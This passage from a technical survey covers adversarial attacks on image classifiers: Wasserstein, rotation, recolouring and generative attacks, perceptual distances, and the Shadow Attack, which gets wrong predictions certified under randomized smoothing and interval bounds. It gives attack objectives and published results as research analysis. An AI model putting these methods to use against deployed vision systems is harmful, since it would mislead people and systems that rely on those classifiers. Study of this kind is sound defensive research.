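Two other results fit this reading. Hu and colleagues found that the original attack left the network at 77% accuracy at a scaled radius of 1,000, which would be about 0.11, and Wong and colleagues had reported 76% at 0.1. The stronger attack left it at 35% at a scaled radius of 50, or about 0.0054, while Wu and colleagues measured 42% at 0.005. If the conversion is right, the network that seemed to keep 76% accuracy at a radius of 0.1 keeps about 20% at a ninth of that radius.

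Wu and colleagues blamed the projection and Hu and colleagues blamed the step, but their explanations are compatible. Hu and colleagues kept the entropy term, and their larger steps push the picture far enough out for the projection to work properly, as Wu and colleagues had observed.

Hu and colleagues then trained their own networks on the stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 network classified 84.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, 52% at a scaled radius of 100, and 43% at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Accuracy should fall further when the radius grows eightfold, so the attack has probably stalled on these pictures, and we can learn little about the network from the 43% at the larger radii.

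### Shifts, turns and blurs

If the Wasserstein distance better matches the changes that happen to real pictures, a network trained to resist Wasserstein attacks should handle those changes better. Hu and colleagues tested this with distortions that no attacker had chosen. They shifted the pictures by a share of their width, rotated them, and blurred them with filters a few pixels wide. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MNIST for an ordinary network and for the one they trained on Wasserstein attacks.

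| Distortion | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, trained | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 84.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Shift of 5% | 94.5% | 84.0% | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| Shift of 20% | 93.6% | 81.7% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| Rotation of 5° | 91.6% | 82.8% | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| Rotation of 20° | 64.1% | 70.6% | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 35.1% | 69.5% | 98.6% | 88.0% |
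| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 15.4% | 24.7% | 62.4% | 58.4% |

The training made things worse in most rows, largely because it had already lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Hu and colleagues count blurring on CIFAR-10 as the only case where it worked, but it also helped with the largest rotation on CIFAR-10, by about six points.

They suggest that the training radius was too small. On CIFAR-10, the mildest of their distortions had a Wasserstein distance of about 0.8 from the original, roughly 25 times the radius at which the trained network's accuracy had already fallen to 52%. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel can produce a distance of up to 1.0 per channel, because all of the brightness moves. The threat model was meant to give shifts a small distance. That distance is small compared with their size in an Lp norm, but still much larger than an adversary needs. An attacker who can choose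 where every unit of brightness goes fools an ordinary network by moving half a per cent of it.

The 5 by 5 shortcut also limits the training, because a plan that moves brightness at most two pixels can't represent a three-pixel shift, however large the budget.

Blur may be the exception because Hu and colleagues kept the entropy term. This term favours spreading each pixel's brightness over its neighbours, as a blur does, so training may have unintentionally included something like blurred pictures. Hu and colleagues did not test this.

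Their second explanation is that the Wasserstein ball contains too many kinds of perturbation. In a shift, all of the brightness moves the same way, and in a rotation or a blur, neighbouring pixels' brightness moves in related ways. The ball also contains plans in which each pixel's brightness moves in an unrelated direction, and a network has to withstand all of them. They propose limiting how much the moves in a plan may differ from each other. A pure shift would always meet this limit, since every unit of brightness moves by the same vector. But the limit isn't convex, so mixing two allowed plans can produce one that isn't allowed, and the existing algorithms don't handle it.

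Hu and colleagues say that training on shifted and rotated pictures works well as a defense against shifts and rotations alone. The Wasserstein threat model is for the harder case where the defender doesn't know which rearrangement to expect.

### Later attacks with the same name

Some recent work uses "Wasserstein" in a different sense. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) describes an attack that moves probability mass between data points. This mass is the weight each example carries in the data set, and a transport plan can split one example's weight among several altered versions of it. Pixel brightness isn't part of the attack's budget, so robustness figures from the two kinds of attack can't be compared.

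Wang and colleagues, by contrast, kept the original idea and applied it to heartbeat recordings. A recording is a single row of values, so the running-total formula gives the exact distance and the attacker needs no transport plan. To return to the ball, they use gradient descent to reduce the distance until the recording is close enough to the original. This finds an allowed recording, though not necessarily the nearest one. Because the descent can reach a poor solution if it starts too far away, they first clip the recording to an L-infinity limit and then reduce its Wasserstein distance.

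They tested the attack on several kinds of network and several heartbeat data sets, and it changed the predicted label at a high rate for most of them. Loosening the L-infinity limit at a fixed Wasserstein budget at first made the attack more successful. On two of the three data sets they discuss, loosening it further made the attack less successful, even though it gave the attacker more recordings to choose from. As with the capped Frank-Wolfe attack on MNIST, the drop comes from a weakness in the search, so the networks are probably weaker at the loose limits than the published success rates suggest.

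## How can an image change greatly and still look natural?

A small rotation uses up a large Wasserstein budget, and a change of colour falls outside that threat model altogether, because brightness cannot move between colour channels. People still recognise the object in both cases. An unrestricted adversarial example may differ from any original by any amount. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define the set of them as

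$$\mathcal{A}_u=\{x\in\mathcal{O} : o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

where 𝒪 is the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) is the label people would give and f(x) is the classifier's label. The formula doesn't mention an original image or a distance. It therefore covers small-norm attacks too, and even an ordinary photograph that the classifier happens to get wrong.

Without a small norm limit, researchers can't assume that a changed image keeps its original label. They have to ask people to label the image or rely on a substitute, such as the assumption that rotating a photograph by 20 degrees does not change what it shows.

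"Natural" is also ambiguous, because an altered image can keep its true label but look edited, or look like a genuine photograph of something else. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes the unrestricted threat model from a narrower "perceptual" one, which allows only changes that people can't see. A patch fits the unrestricted model but usually not the perceptual one.

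### Turning and shifting

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by roughly 10% of its size in each direction. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to (u′, v′), where

$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=v\cos\theta+u\sin\theta+\delta v$$

The attacker chooses only the angle θ and the two shifts, so they can try a grid of 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations, without knowing the network's parameters. Engstrom and colleagues compared this grid with random guesses and with 200 steps of gradient ascent on the three numbers. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

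| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random choice | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random choices | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, searching for adversarial rotations by gradient ascent did about as badly as a single random guess. For small-norm attacks, Mądry and colleagues had found that gradient searches from many starting points end at similar losses. With rotations, the loss has many low peaks, and on MNIST large flat areas, so the search gets stuck. A designer who tested a defence against rotations with gradients alone would greatly overestimate how well it works.

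Adversarial training against L-infinity noise gave little or no protection. The network trained this way kept 6.0% accuracy against the grid on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on MNIST, where the ordinary network kept 26.0%.

Rotation pushes the corners of a picture out of view and leaves black areas, so the networks might have failed because information was missing from the picture. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures with a black margin, which kept the whole original in view. Accuracy against the grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

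Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures raised ImageNet accuracy against the grid only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture raised it to 52.8% without lowering ordinary accuracy. Taking a vote among the network's predictions on several randomly turned copies of each input brought the best result to 56%.

A dog turned by 30 degrees is plainly still a dog, although nobody checked the labels in this experiment. It is less certain that the picture still looks natural. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) argue in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* that black borders and tilted objects can reveal that an image has been rotated.

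### Changing the colours

Their own attack recolours the picture, based on the observation that people identify objects mainly by shape. It uses a colour system that describes each pixel by hue (its position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). The attack leaves value unchanged. It shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount and the saturation of every pixel by another fixed amount, so it adds no noise to the image.

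Rotating the hue of a red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) by a third of the colour wheel turns it green (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). This changes two of its three values by 0.6, or 153 steps out of 255, which is about 19 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8.

The attacker makes up to 1,000 random tries per image. The first changes only the hue, and later ones allow gradually larger changes in saturation. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, and the first try succeeded on more than 14% of the images. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. When Hosseini and Poovendran added randomly recoloured images to VGG16's training data, its accuracy under the attack was 69.1%, though they expected the network to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change.

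They ran no human study and offer only sample pictures as evidence that the altered images keep their labels. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, since none of its ten classes depends on colour and a blue frog is still a frog. The assumption would be much less safe for a classifier that must tell oranges from lemons, or a red traffic light from a green one.

### Images made from scratch

Song and colleagues dropped the original picture entirely. They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image while a second network learns to tell its images from real ones. Theirs also takes a label y, so g(z, y) should be a new image of class y. The attacker searches for the z that minimises

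$$-\log f(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y))\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\}\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y\mid g(z,y))$$

The first term makes the attacked classifier f return the wrong label. The second keeps each of the m numbers in z close to a random starting point z⁰, so that the search does not produce the same image every time. The third favors images that c, a separate classifier trained alongside the generator, still assigns to the intended class y.

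That third term is only a substitute for human judgement, so they also showed every image to five paid annotators and took the majority's label. Annotators could answer that an image belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time. An attack counted as a success only if the annotators chose the intended class.

The attacks succeeded 85.2% of the time against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where the best published small-norm attack had succeeded 10.4% of the time. Against adversarially trained networks that classify house numbers and the gender of celebrity faces, the rates were 84.2% and 91.1%. The other 15% or so of the MNIST attacks also fooled the network, but human annotators did not see the intended digit in those images, so counting them would have made the success rate misleadingly high.

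A network of the same design with no special training classified 95.1% of the successful MNIST images as the annotators had, which gives some further support for the labels. The result also means that the images exploited one network's particular mistakes and mostly did not transfer.

In a separate test, annotators saw a generated digit next to a real one and correctly picked the fake 76.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the attacker instead used PGD with enough noise (a limit of 0.31) to fool the network as often, annotators picked the altered digit 92.9% of the time. The network in that comparison was certified against small changes, but the certificate covers neither kind of image. The generated digits kept their labels well and looked more natural than the noisy ones, though people could still usually tell them from real digits.

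### Diffusion models, and what people make of the results

Newer attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a picture over many small steps. In *ScoreAdv* (2025), each step removes some noise as usual, shifts the image slightly along the gradient that favours the wrong label, and then mixes in an equally noisy copy of a reference picture to preserve the content. Fooling the model conflicts with preserving the content, so *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) separates the two aims into stages, one for staying close to the original's appearance and one for fooling the model. The more recent *IDATA* (2026) targets models the attacker has no access to.

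Papers on such attacks often claim that people can't notice the changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim for three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks, with 346 participants. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, so that they needed more than small noise to succeed. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 attack images that had fooled the model, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

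The usual statistical test looks for a difference between two groups, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are the same. Fazlija and colleagues therefore passed an attack only if they found statistical evidence that its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs.

| Attack | Method | Success against the network | Rating, attack images | Rating, real images |
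|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran's | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

None of the attacks passed. Even the smallest gap, AdvPP's, was 1.1 points, more than five times the margin. AdvPP was also the weakest attack, while the strongest, Natural Color Fool, was the easiest to spot. Based only on ratings of the attack images, the simple hue shift from 2018 looked more natural than two of the three diffusion attacks.

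The study was a hard test for the attacks because participants had read an explanation of how people edit images and were looking for edits, unlike someone glancing at a photograph. Attacking a robust network may also have required larger changes than the attacks' designers had needed. But a low rating matters only to an attacker who has to be subtle, and Gilmer and colleagues argued that many attackers don't have to be.

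The ratings also don't measure whether people would still give each image its original label. Fazlija and colleagues require this in their definition of an unrestricted example, but they asked participants only whether an image looked modified. They describe ACA's images as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, with the main object drawn in an abstract way. Some of ACA's 42.8% may therefore be images that a person would also label differently.

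Automatic measures of image quality were no substitute for human judgment. Combined, they ranked Natural Color Fool first, the reverse of the human verdict. One reason may be that several of them compare statistics of whole sets of images, so they can miss a fault that is obvious in each picture.

### Patches disguised as pictures

An attacker can also make a patch look natural. Brown and colleagues disguised one as a tie-dye pattern, but it had to be much larger to work as often as an undisguised patch.

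A generative model offers another way to do it. Instead of adjusting the patch's pixels, the attacker adjusts the generator's input z and pastes the resulting picture into many scenes:

$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log\Pr(\hat y\mid A(g(z),x,l,t))\big]$$

Here A pastes the patch into picture x, as in the toaster attack. The patch will look like something the generator learned to draw, such as an animal or a logo, for any z the search finds. To attack a detector, the attacker replaces the target label's probability with a hiding loss like the one Thys and colleagues used.

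Requiring a patch to look natural can't make the best possible patch stronger, because an unrestricted search over pixels could have chosen the same pattern. A 50-by-50-pixel color patch has 7,500 values to adjust, while an image generator might have only about a hundred inputs. But searches rarely find the best patch, and restrictions sometimes help them, as a moderate smoothness penalty did in Woo and Lee's tests. Generated images are usually smooth too, so an attacker may regain some of the strength lost to the restriction, particularly once a camera has blurred the fine detail.

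For a printed patch, naturalness depends on whether someone standing in the scene would find the sticker odd. The photograph itself is genuine, so the participants in Fazlija and colleagues' study would be right to call it real even if the sticker looked odd. Disguising the patch can also defeat the attack. If it looks so much like a dog that people see a picture of a dog, a detector that reports a dog there has arguably made no mistake.

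### When the change really does alter the label

Norm-bounded perturbations can also change an image's true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes two opposite failures. A model can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the true label hasn't changed, as with the usual adversarial example, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the true label has changed.

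To find the second kind, the researchers took an MNIST digit, searched the training set for the most similar digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it. In one case, altering 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a limit on how many pixels could change, the attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37%, and one of the researchers, editing 50 digits by hand, succeeded on 88%.

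Networks designed to resist small changes did worse on these images than an ordinary network. On the images that people had relabelled under the 0.4 limit, the ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time and one robust network, Binary-ABS, only 8%. In earlier tests, Binary-ABS had scored 60% accuracy under attacks of that size. Those tests took the label from the original digit, so a network was marked correct if it still answered "3" after the picture had become a 5. The same thing happened with a network whose resistance to such changes had been mathematically proven.

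The sets of relabelled images contained a few dozen images at most, and the correct label is easy to change on MNIST because its digits are plain strokes and researchers use unusually large limits. Changes within the small limits usual for photographs generally leave the correct label the same. But Tramèr and colleagues also give an ImageNet example in which an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. A network that resists every change of that size would still label the pineapple image a goldfinch.

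An unrestricted attack can change what an image shows, so the model's new answer may be correct. An evaluation that treats every changed answer as a failure, without asking people what the images show, therefore counts some correct answers as failures. Training on those images with their old labels would teach the model to give wrong answers.

### Measuring distance with a neural network

Researchers could avoid these difficulties with a distance that matches human sight. They could then set a limit as they do for norms, and allow a shift or a change of colour only while it stays hard to see. Laidlaw and colleagues used one called LPIPS, for "learned perceptual image patch similarity" (these patches are just small areas of an image). It feeds both images to a trained network, usually the early image classifier AlexNet, and compares the network's internal values:

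$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

where φ(x) lists the outputs of all the layers, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size.

The researchers tested LPIPS distance on about 2,800 pairs of images, each a photograph and an attacked version of it, using seven kinds of attack at three strengths. People saw each image for one second and said whether the two were the same. For each kind and strength of attack, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94, much higher than for L2 distance.

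That is strong evidence about averages but much weaker evidence about any single image. When Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures with people's ratings of individual attack images, the best measure's correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.3. Their participants judged whether an image looked edited, not whether it matched an original, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But a threat model has to specify which changes are allowed for each image.

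Laidlaw and colleagues then ran adversarial training with LPIPS distance in place of the norm. They tested the network on 100 ImageNet classes under five attacks not used in its training: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, distortions of the JPEG compression, small warps and recolouring. It correctly classified 32.5% of the images under all five, compared with 12.3% for a network adversarially trained on L2 noise and 0.5% for one trained on L-infinity noise. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6%, down from 89.1% with ordinary training.

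This is a real gain against attacks the network was not trained on, but it remains weak within its own threat model. The paper's strongest attack, which searches directly for images within the LPIPS limit, cut the network's accuracy to 2.4%.

The distance can also be attacked, because a neural network computes it. *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out that such measures inherit the sensitivity of the features they use. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes too faint to see often reversed which of two images a measure rated closer to a third, without changing people's judgement. *LipSim* (2023) describes tiny changes that made DreamSim, a newer measure, give large distances between images that look identical.

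If the measured distance is too large for an image that looks identical to the original, the image falls outside the threat model's limit, and neither training nor testing covers it. If the distance is too small, the limit would include images that look clearly different, perhaps with a new label. Laidlaw and colleagues partly checked for the second error by including their own LPIPS attacks in the human study, and the correlation held.

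Better measures can reduce both errors, but Tramèr and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can go. If a distance always put two images with the same label closer together than two with different labels, anyone with one labelled example of each class could classify every new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. A threat model only needs every image within a small distance of the original to keep the same label, which is an easier requirement. But the larger the changes attackers make, the more of the full classification problem the distance has to solve.

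## How can a wrong prediction carry a valid robustness certificate?

An attacker's large, natural-looking change moves an image outside the L2 or L-infinity ball that its certificate covers. The altered image can still get its own certificate, because the model computes one for each image. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so a wrong prediction can also be certified.

### A vote over noisy copies

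Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier f into one with L2 certificates. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with f, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), with a standard deviation of σ for every pixel value. Suppose the top class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B. The smoothed classifier g then returns the same class for every image within an L2 distance of

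$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to a single other class. This simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

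The proof works because moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that 99% of the copies in the old cloud got the label "banana", and looks for the classifier that fits this fact and loses the most votes after the move. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its errors on the side the cloud moves towards. Its share of "banana" votes after the move is

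$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

For a move of length 1.0 this is Φ(2.33 − 2), or 63%, so "banana" still wins. At length 1.16 the share falls to one half. Every other classifier with the same starting share keeps at least as large a share after the move, so the defender does not need to know the network's internals. No larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone, because for any longer move some classifier with those shares would change its answer.

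The defender has to estimate the shares by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius was too large. If the lower limit was one half or less, the procedure abstained. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the defender can conclude only that the share is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

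They trained ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet pictures so that it could classify the copies. The smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% in the version for the smallest radius to 44% in the version for the largest. The 50-by-50-pixel patch in the earlier example has an L2 size of 43.3, more than 14 times the largest of these radii.

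### Ranges pushed through the network

Interval bound propagation certifies L-infinity changes without noise or sampling. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, replace each pixel value with the range of values the attacker may give it. They then compute the range that each of the network's internal values can take, layer by layer. They store a range as its centre μ and its half-width r. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, the new range is

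$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Take two inputs, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, which the attacker may change by up to 0.1 each, and a unit that computes 2a − b. The centre is 0.8 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The next step in most networks replaces negative values with zero, and the defender simply does this to both ends of the range.

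At the last layer the defender has a range for the score of every class. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

The ranges are often too wide because the calculation treats every internal value as independent. Suppose one unit computes a + b, another computes a − b, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The true result is 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6, but the calculation gives 0 to 0.8. A prediction without a certificate may therefore still be robust.

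Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by training the network on its own worst-case scores, taking the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. The network learned weights that kept the ranges narrow. Certified accuracy, measured with a slower exact solver where it finished in time, was 92% on MNIST at a limit of 0.3 and 32% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it was only 6% at 1/255.

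### What the certificate proves

For an L2 certificate of radius R, the proven statement is

$$\|x'-x\|_2<R\ \Rightarrow\ g(x')=g(x)$$

where x is the image that somebody submitted. The correct label appears nowhere in it, and neither does the history of x.

A defender can still use the certificate to rule out a change smaller than R as the cause of a wrong label. If an attacker made x by changing a genuine photograph by less than R, the photograph is inside the ball too, so the model would have given it the same label. The label could still be wrong because of a larger change, or because the model was already wrong about the photograph.

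*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what certificates do for security, gives an extreme example. A smoothed classifier that gave the same class 75% of the votes on every possible image would be useless, but with σ = 0.5 it would certify every image with a radius of 0.34.

They also object to the usual description of the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description holds only when someone knows that the prediction is correct, as researchers do with a labelled test set. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction. If the submitted image is adversarial, that image may be one that the model classifies correctly.

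Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct predictions. But it measures a model's average performance on test images, and someone who uses the model on a new image sees a label and a radius and cannot tell whether the label is correct.

### The Shadow Attack

An ordinary attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the altered image is close to the boundary between two labels and its certified radius is near zero. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that a radius of zero would probably prompt the defender to inspect the image. It calls an attack "confident" if the altered image gets a certified radius above zero.

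*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack designed to produce wrong answers with large certificates. The attack has to make a fairly large change to the image, because the model gives one label throughout the certified ball around the original and another throughout the ball around the altered image, so the two balls can't overlap. If their radii are 0.47 and 0.65, the change must have an L2 length of at least 1.12, which is about 5 steps out of 255 per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

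The Shadow Attack puts no fixed limit on the size of the change. It uses three penalties to make a large change hard to notice:

$$\min_{\delta,\ \bar y\neq y}\ L(x+\delta,\bar y)+\lambda_1\,TV(\delta)+\lambda_2\,C(\delta)+\lambda_3\,D(\delta)$$

The attacker minimises this sum. Its first term is the network's loss for a wrong label ȳ, and the other terms are the penalties, each multiplied by its own weight λ.

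- TV is the total variation, here of the change instead of a patch. Penalising it keeps the change smooth.
- C grows with the average change in each colour channel. The attack needs this because adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the total variation at zero, however large the amount.
- D grows when the red, green and blue values of a pixel change by different amounts. Penalising it makes the attack lighten or darken areas of the picture, as a shadow does, without changing their colour much.

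To attack a smoothed classifier, Ghiasi and colleagues averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies of the altered image, which applies the idea of expectation over transformation to noise. The certified radius depends on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, so pushing all the copies towards the same wrong label changes the prediction and increases the radius. The smoothness of the perturbation probably helps too, since heavy noise hides a faint, fine pattern more easily than a broad shadow.

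On CIFAR-10, the attack targeted every wrong label and kept the best result. Repeating this for all 999 wrong labels of an ImageNet image would have taken too long, so it targeted only ten. The full attack always found an adversarial image when the smoothed classifier had not abstained on the original. A stricter version, which changes all three colour channels by exactly the same amount, succeeded 98.5% of the time.

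The table gives the average certified radius for natural and attacked images, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Noise σ | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 (0.056) | 0.22 (0.005) | not reported | not reported |
| 0.25 | 0.30 (0.111) | 0.35 (0.062) | 0.30 (0.109) | 0.31 (0.109) |
| 0.50 | 0.47 (0.234) | 0.65 (0.14) | 0.61 (0.217) | 0.38 (0.191) |
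| 1.00 | 0.78 (0.556) | 0.85 (0.442) | 1.04 (0.519) | 0.64 (0.322) |

According to the paper's summary, the attacked images got larger radii on average than the natural ones. This is true at every noise level on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is true only at σ = 0.25, where the difference was just 0.01. At the two higher noise levels there, the attacked images' radii were almost 40% smaller than those of natural images. A search over all the wrong labels might have closed some of this gap, but these figures don't show how much.

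The difference matters to a defender who wants to use the radius to detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, rejecting images with small radii would remove more natural images than attacked ones. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the method would be weak, though better than nothing. Rejecting every image with a radius below 0.38 would catch about half of the attacked images, but it would also reject about one natural image in seven if the natural radii followed a bell curve.

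At the lowest noise level on CIFAR-10, the attacked images all got nearly the same radius, with a standard deviation of 0.005, probably because the radii had reached the cap set by the number of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies the cap would be about 0.46, so Ghiasi and colleagues may have used far fewer. If so, the radii in the table are smaller than a full certification would give.

Their evidence that the altered images look natural is a set of sample pictures, including a black swan that the smoothed network labels "hook". They didn't ask people to label the images or judge whether someone had edited them.

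### Certificates from interval bounds

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity certificates from CROWN-IBP, a refinement of interval bound propagation. They lowered the worst-case loss that the defender used in training, so that even the least favourable scores in the score ranges supported the wrong label. Attacks that aimed only for a wrong label worked less well, because more of the resulting images lacked a certificate.

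They report failure rates for the networks and for the attack. Subtracting these from 100% gives the share of natural images with a correct, certified prediction and the share of attacked images with a wrong, certified one. The figures below are averages over each group of networks.

| Certified limit | Networks | Natural images: correct and certified | Attacked images: wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
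| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

In every group, attacked images got certified wrong answers more often than natural images got certified right ones. The paper's text gives the attack's success rate at 2/255 as roughly 15%, which doesn't match its table. Results also varied between networks, from 34% to 54% among the small ones at 2/255.

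These figures probably overstate the attack's effect. The networks already mislabelled some natural images, perhaps with a certificate, and an attack on one of those images would count as a success even if it achieved little. Ghiasi and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

### Generated images against certified models

Song and colleagues also tested their generated digits on two MNIST networks with L-infinity certificates. The stronger one, by Kolter and Wong, had certificates for 94.2% of the test images at a limit of 0.1, so attacks within that limit could succeed on at most 5.8% of them. For each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images that the network mislabelled and asked people what the images showed. For 88.8% of the images, most annotators chose the intended digit. The other network had a weaker guarantee, which allowed attacks within the limit to succeed on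 up to 35% of test images, and most annotators chose the intended digit for 86.6% of the images generated against it.

The 88.8% and the 5.8% are shares of different sets of images. Every generated image fooled the network by design, and people could still read 88.8% of them. The 5.8% is an upper bound on the share of test images that an attacker could alter successfully. Legibility varied by digit, from 57.3% for images meant to be a 1 to 96.3% for images meant to be an 8. Still, the experiment shows that a network with a strong guarantee on test images can be wrong about thousands of legible digits.

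The attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the certified network. The legible images that Song and colleagues had made to fool Mądry's adversarially trained network also reduced the Kolter and Wong network's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.3%. Adding noise of up to 0.3 to those images reduced it to 63.0%.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on larger images in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They used StyleGAN, an image generator with separate inputs for overall style and fine random detail, and adjusted one or the other until a classifier failed. People still gave the intended label to 98.7% of the images with altered style and 99.7% of those with altered detail. The researchers then tested a smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 on 400 images of each kind, showing objects such as cars and cats. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 21.7%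 on images with altered style and 37.8% on images with altered detail.

They apparently made the images to fool an ordinary network, Inception v3, and then tried them on the smoothed one. If so, an attack on the smoothed network itself would probably fool it more often. Neither Poursaeed and colleagues nor Song and colleagues computed certificates for the generated images, so their results show that certified models make mistakes on such images, but not how many of those mistakes come with a certificate. The Shadow Attack is better evidence that wrong predictions can be certified.

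### Has anyone broken these defences?

Poursaeed and colleagues write that their attack can break certified defences, and Ghiasi and colleagues make a similar claim in their paper's title. Neither attack contradicts a theorem. In every case the altered image lies outside the ball around the original, and the prediction stays constant inside the ball around the altered image, as the certificate guarantees. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates are technically correct, and Song and colleagues say that their result doesn't mean the defence is broken, because they used a different threat model.

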